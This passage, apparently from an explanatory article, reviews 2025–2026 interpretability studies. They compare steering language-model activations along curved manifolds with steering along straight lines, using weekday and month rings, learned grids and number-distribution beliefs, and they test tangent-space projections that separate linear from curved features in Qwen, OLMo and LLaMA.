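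If weekdays were one-hot, the midpoint between Monday and Thursday would be half of each, with no component for Tuesday or Wednesday, so the straight path would jump from one day to the other. A curve through the seven orthogonal vectors in calendar order would still pass through every day. Finding that the curved path is smooth and the straight one jumps therefore doesn't rule out one-hot features.

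### Weekdays, months, letters and ages

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (May 2026), Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues compared the two kinds of path in Llama 3.1 8B. They used simple addition questions, such as "What day is four days after Monday?" or a question about the age of someone five years older than Alice. For each possible answer, they averaged the activations at the last token in layer 28, then fitted a smooth curve through the averages in the 64 dimensions where the activations varied most.

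They fitted a second curve to the model's normal predictions. When the answer was Friday, for example, most of the remaining probability went to nearby days, so the predictions for the seven days also formed a ring. The researchers used this curve to judge whether steering produced natural outputs. At 50 points along each path, they measured the distance from the model's prediction p to the nearest prediction q on the curve, using

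−log(√(p₁q₁) + √(p₂q₂) + …).

The distance is 0 if the two predictions are identical. If p gives Monday and Thursday a probability of 0.5 each and q gives Monday a probability of 1, the distance is −log √0.5 ≈ 0.35.

Steering along the activation curve moved probability steadily through neighbouring values, while steering along the straight path often made it jump between distant ones. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a shorter account of the same work, shows a straight path on which the predicted tokens aren't weekdays. On average, the straight path's total distance from natural predictions was 2.8 times as large as the curve's.

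But the straight path replaced the whole activation, while the curve replaced only the 64 dimensions and kept the rest from the original prompt. That difference could explain some of the advantage.

In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) removed it by confining both paths to 64 dimensions. They used the same four tasks but the instruction-tuned version of the model. The table gives each study's distance from natural predictions, where lower is better. The scales differ, so only comparisons within a study are meaningful.

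| Task | Wurgaft and colleagues: curve | Straight line | Oozeer and colleagues: curve | Straight line |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.101 | 0.101 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.115 | 0.112 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.023 | 0.026 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.208 | 0.188 |

When the same dimensions were replaced, the curve's advantage almost disappeared. This doesn't refute the original result, because neither path steered the second model well, and two methods that barely work can easily get similar scores. At the end of the weekday paths, the target was the most likely token for only 29 per cent of pairs. For months and ages, the target was always the most likely token, but its probability was only about 13 or 14 per cent.

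Oozeer and colleagues also learned a path from differences between the model's predictions, without being given the order of the values. Steering along this path replaced the whole activation, which they acknowledge explains part of its success. On weekdays, its predictions were about a twelfth as far from natural ones as those of the other two paths, and it visited 63 per cent of the days in between. On ages, it reached the target but visited only 14 per cent of the ages in between, and its predictions were less natural than those of either other path. So the benefit of a curved path depends on the task and on how researchers choose the curve.

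Even the original result provides little evidence about how the model adds. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B has its answer by about layer 25, so steering at layer 28 changes an answer the model has already calculated.

### From predictions back to activations

Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse. They chose a path through natural predictions, such as Thursday to Sunday by way of Friday and Saturday, and searched for activations that would produce it. The search started from a straight line, but the activation path it found bent towards the activation curve. For weekdays, the match with the curve had an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. The figures were 0.75 and 0.32 for months, 0.78 and 0.23 for letters, and 0.47 and 0.24 for ages.

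This makes it less likely that the fitting method alone produced the curve. But the chosen predictions already passed through Friday and Saturday, so the search had to find activations that produce those answers. With a one-hot code, the same search would probably also find a path that bends towards the stored values.

They also report that distances along the activation curve correlated strongly with distances along the prediction curve, at 0.89 for months and at least 0.99 for the other tasks. These correlations are less impressive than they look, because any two curves that pass through the same values in the same order, with fairly even spacing, will have highly correlated distances.

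The researchers positioned each weekday and month by its angle in the first two principal components, not by its place in the calendar. This gives better evidence of structure because the fit didn't impose the order.

In the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, the weekdays had a second dimension. When the researchers asked the model to add as many as 20 days, the averages formed several rings, one for each range of added days. Steering around a ring changed the predicted day, and predictions were less certain on the rings for larger additions. A position on the surface formed by these rings therefore describes both the answer and the model's uncertainty.

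### A grid learned from the prompt

Co-occurrence in training text can explain why months form a ring, but not a map that first appears in the prompt. Wurgaft and colleagues placed unrelated nouns such as "film" and "rain" on a 5 × 5 grid and gave Llama a 2,048-word random walk between neighbouring squares. They also tested 81 words arranged on a cylinder.

The words' activations came to reflect their row and column positions. The researchers fitted a curved sheet through the activations. Steering along one side of the sheet changed the predicted row but left the column almost unchanged. Steering along a straight path made the predictions jump between the endpoints.

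The researchers supplied the grid positions when they fitted the sheet, so some of this order is built in. But on the cylinder, even straight-line distances between the words' average activations correlated at 0.81 with distances on the sheet of predictions. A one-hot code would give no such correlation, so the model seems to have given unrelated words a shared structure from the prompt alone.

A similar experiment used a small video model of a car in a valley. Steering along a straight line produced blurred cars that jumped to their destination, while steering along the curve moved the car smoothly up the hill. The numerical comparison is weaker evidence because the researchers calculated the model's "predictions" of the car's position from distances between the model's activations.

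### Beliefs about a stream of numbers

In *The Shape of Beliefs* (February 2026), Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues studied steering with a concept that has two continuous parts, the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution. They gave Llama 3.2 1B a long list of whole numbers drawn from such a distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one closely matched the true distribution. The researchers call the model's estimate of the distribution its belief.

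With the standard deviation fixed at 100, the activations for means from 300 to 700 lay on a curve. The researchers tried to move the mean from 300 to 500 without changing the spread. Moving halfway along the straight line towards the average activation for 700 gave roughly the right mean but made the predictions much too spread out. Following the curve kept the standard deviation close to 100. They show this difference in plots but don't summarise it in a single number.

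A straight line could in principle have worked for normal distributions, because the final activation determines log-odds almost linearly, apart from a rescaling step. Averaging the log-odds of two normal distributions with means of 300 and 700 and standard deviations of 100 gives exactly a normal distribution with mean 500 and standard deviation 100, whereas averaging their probabilities gives two humps with an overall standard deviation of √(100² + 200²) ≈ 224. The straight line failed, so the model evidently arranges its beliefs differently.

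Steering with probes gave a similar contrast. Moving along the difference between the probes for means of 300 and 700 increased the spread. Following a smooth path through the probes for intermediate means preserved the spread, but only for means between about 300 and 500.

The researchers also tested whether the mean and the spread contribute separately and additively to the activation. They measured how the activation changed when only the mean or only the spread varied, then added the two changes to predict activations where both differed. The predictions missed the true positions, even though the two curves had looked orthogonal. So the activation isn't the sum of a point on a mean curve and a point on a spread curve, at least for the curves they fitted.

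An independent researcher reproduced most of the study with the same model, including the curves, the contrast in steering and the finding that the two changes do not add together. Two findings about the probes replicated less well. Probes interpolated between neighbouring means matched the trained ones much less closely than in the original, even when the researcher ran the published code. The original also found that the probes spanned more dimensions in later layers, then fewer in the last one. With a different training algorithm, they spanned few dimensions in every layer, so the number depends partly on how the probes are fitted.

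The reproduction makes it unlikely that the steering result came from a coding error or chance, but it doesn't extend the result to concepts other than numbers.

### The route the model takes itself

Sarfati and colleagues also studied how Llama's belief changes without steering. They gave it 1,000 numbers with a mean of 300, then switched the mean to 700. The model's predicted mean adjusted quickly, but its predictions became much more spread out and took about 300 more numbers to narrow again. So the model didn't follow the curve of beliefs with a standard deviation of 100 on its own, even though steering along that curve works.

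Steering, like patching, can succeed for the wrong reason. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many kinds of intervention push activations outside their natural range. The shift is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, but it can activate hidden pathways that produce the expected answer. According to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), nobody knows which interventions on a real network succeed for the right reason.

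Following a curve through natural activations should reduce this risk but not remove it, because Wurgaft and colleagues' method combines a point on the curve with the remainder of another prompt's activation, and that combination might never occur naturally.

Unreliable straight-line steering is not enough to show that a concept lies on a curve. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) instead attributes steering's unpredictable effects to concepts that are linear but not orthogonal, which makes the result depend on the particular input.

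### Separating straight from curved parts

In *How to Track Your Tangent Space* (November 2026), Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues proposed a test that doesn't require choosing a concept first. The test uses the tangent space at an activation, which contains the directions in which the activation can move slightly while staying among the model's natural activations.

Suppose a linearly encoded feature has one direction c and can be present in any positive amount a. Its possible values a·c form a ray from the origin. Movement along the ray is always along c, so the tangent space at each point is the line spanned by c. That line contains the point a·c itself, so the feature lies in its own tangent space.

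A point on a circle centered at the origin is orthogonal to the circle's tangent at that point. For example, at (0.6, 0.8) the tangent direction is (−0.8, 0.6), and the dot product of the two is −0.48 + 0.48 = 0.

In an activation h = (2, 0.6, 0.8) that combines the two, the first coordinate is a linear feature and the other two give a position on the circle. Projecting h onto its tangent space gives the linear part, (2, 0, 0). The remainder, called the normal part, is the position on the circle, (0, 0.6, 0.8).

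This separation works only if features with one direction vary in strength and the circle stays the same size. If the circle can grow and shrink, as it would if "Tuesday" could be more or less intense, its points fill a plane. The tangent space then contains the whole plane, and the test counts the weekday as linear. A feature with one direction that is either absent or present at one fixed strength has no nearby values, so the test can miss it. The projection therefore tests whether a feature can be scaled, rather than how many dimensions it has.

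The test also gives no information about the angles between features. The vector 2m + c₁ for a cat lies in the space spanned by m and c₁ whether or not these are orthogonal. Both a hierarchy of linear parts and a one-hot code would pass the test.

### A network that adds modulo 53

Mackey and colleagues first tried the projection on a small network with two tasks and 16-dimensional activations. One task was to add two numbers modulo 53, which works like a clock with 53 hours, so 50 + 10 gives 7. The other was to reproduce a list of eight numbers, only two of which were non-zero. The network represented the sums on two circles, which together took up four dimensions, and the list in eight other dimensions.

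When the researchers kept only the tangent part of the activation, the network reproduced the list almost perfectly but did no better than chance at addition. When they kept only the normal part, it added perfectly but reproduced the list badly. This is good causal evidence that the projection separated the two kinds of representation in this network.

The result depended on the method used to estimate the tangent space. The successful method calculated how small changes to the input would change the activation. Using each activation's nearest neighbours worked less well, because some neighbours differed in which list entries were non-zero. The network was also an easy case, because its circles were nearly perfect and it had enough dimensions for every part to have its own.

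### Qwen, OLMo and LLaMA

The researchers then applied the projection to Qwen-2.5 7B, OLMo-2 7B and LLaMA-3.2 3B. They read each part with the J-lens, a tool that uses a layer's average effect on the model's final activations to list the tokens an activation makes more likely. Six sets of tests checked whether an expected token was near the top of this list. The expected token was, for example, the correct spelling of a misspelled word, a suitable rhyme, or an intermediate result in a calculation. The researchers didn't run the models on the projected activations.

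The table shows the share of tests in which the expected token ranked in the top ten, averaged over the six sets. It also shows the expected token's median rank in the arithmetic tests, where 1 is best.

| Model | Top ten: whole | Tangent | Normal | Arithmetic rank: whole | Tangent | Normal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 41% | 55% | 1% | 35 | 6 | 12,942 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 51% | 42% | 35% | 7 | 26 | 3 |
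| LLaMA-3.2 3B | 60% | 57% | 21% | 7 | 17 | 16 |

The tangent part contained most of the readable content in Qwen and LLaMA. In Qwen, it was even easier to read than the whole activation, as if the projection had removed noise. The difference was smaller in OLMo, where the researchers suspect they estimated the tangent space poorly.

Arithmetic was the main exception. In OLMo, the normal component gave better results than the whole activation, and in LLaMA both components did worse than the whole activation. This fits the evidence that some models use curved representations of numbers, but there were only 25 arithmetic tests.

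The exception also depended on the readout. The J-lens uses one average for all activations in a layer. When the researchers instead calculated the effect separately for each activation, the tangent part did far better than the normal part in arithmetic. In OLMo, the median rank was 1 for the tangent part and 74 for the normal part. In LLaMA, the ranks were 2 and 395. The first result therefore can't establish that these models store intermediate results mainly on curves.

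Estimating the tangent space from neighbouring activations made OLMo look much more linear. The expected token was then in the top ten for the tangent part in 50 per cent of tests, and never for the normal part. However, this tangent space contained about 98 per cent of the activation's squared length, so little was left for the normal part.

Whitening the activations also affected the results in LLaMA, raising the normal part's top-ten share from 21 to 45 per cent and lowering the tangent part's from 57 to 52 per cent. The researchers chose the whitening setting that most favoured the normal part, so this is close to a worst case for the tangent part. Still, how much of LLaMA's readable content counts as linear depends partly on how one measures angles in its activation space.
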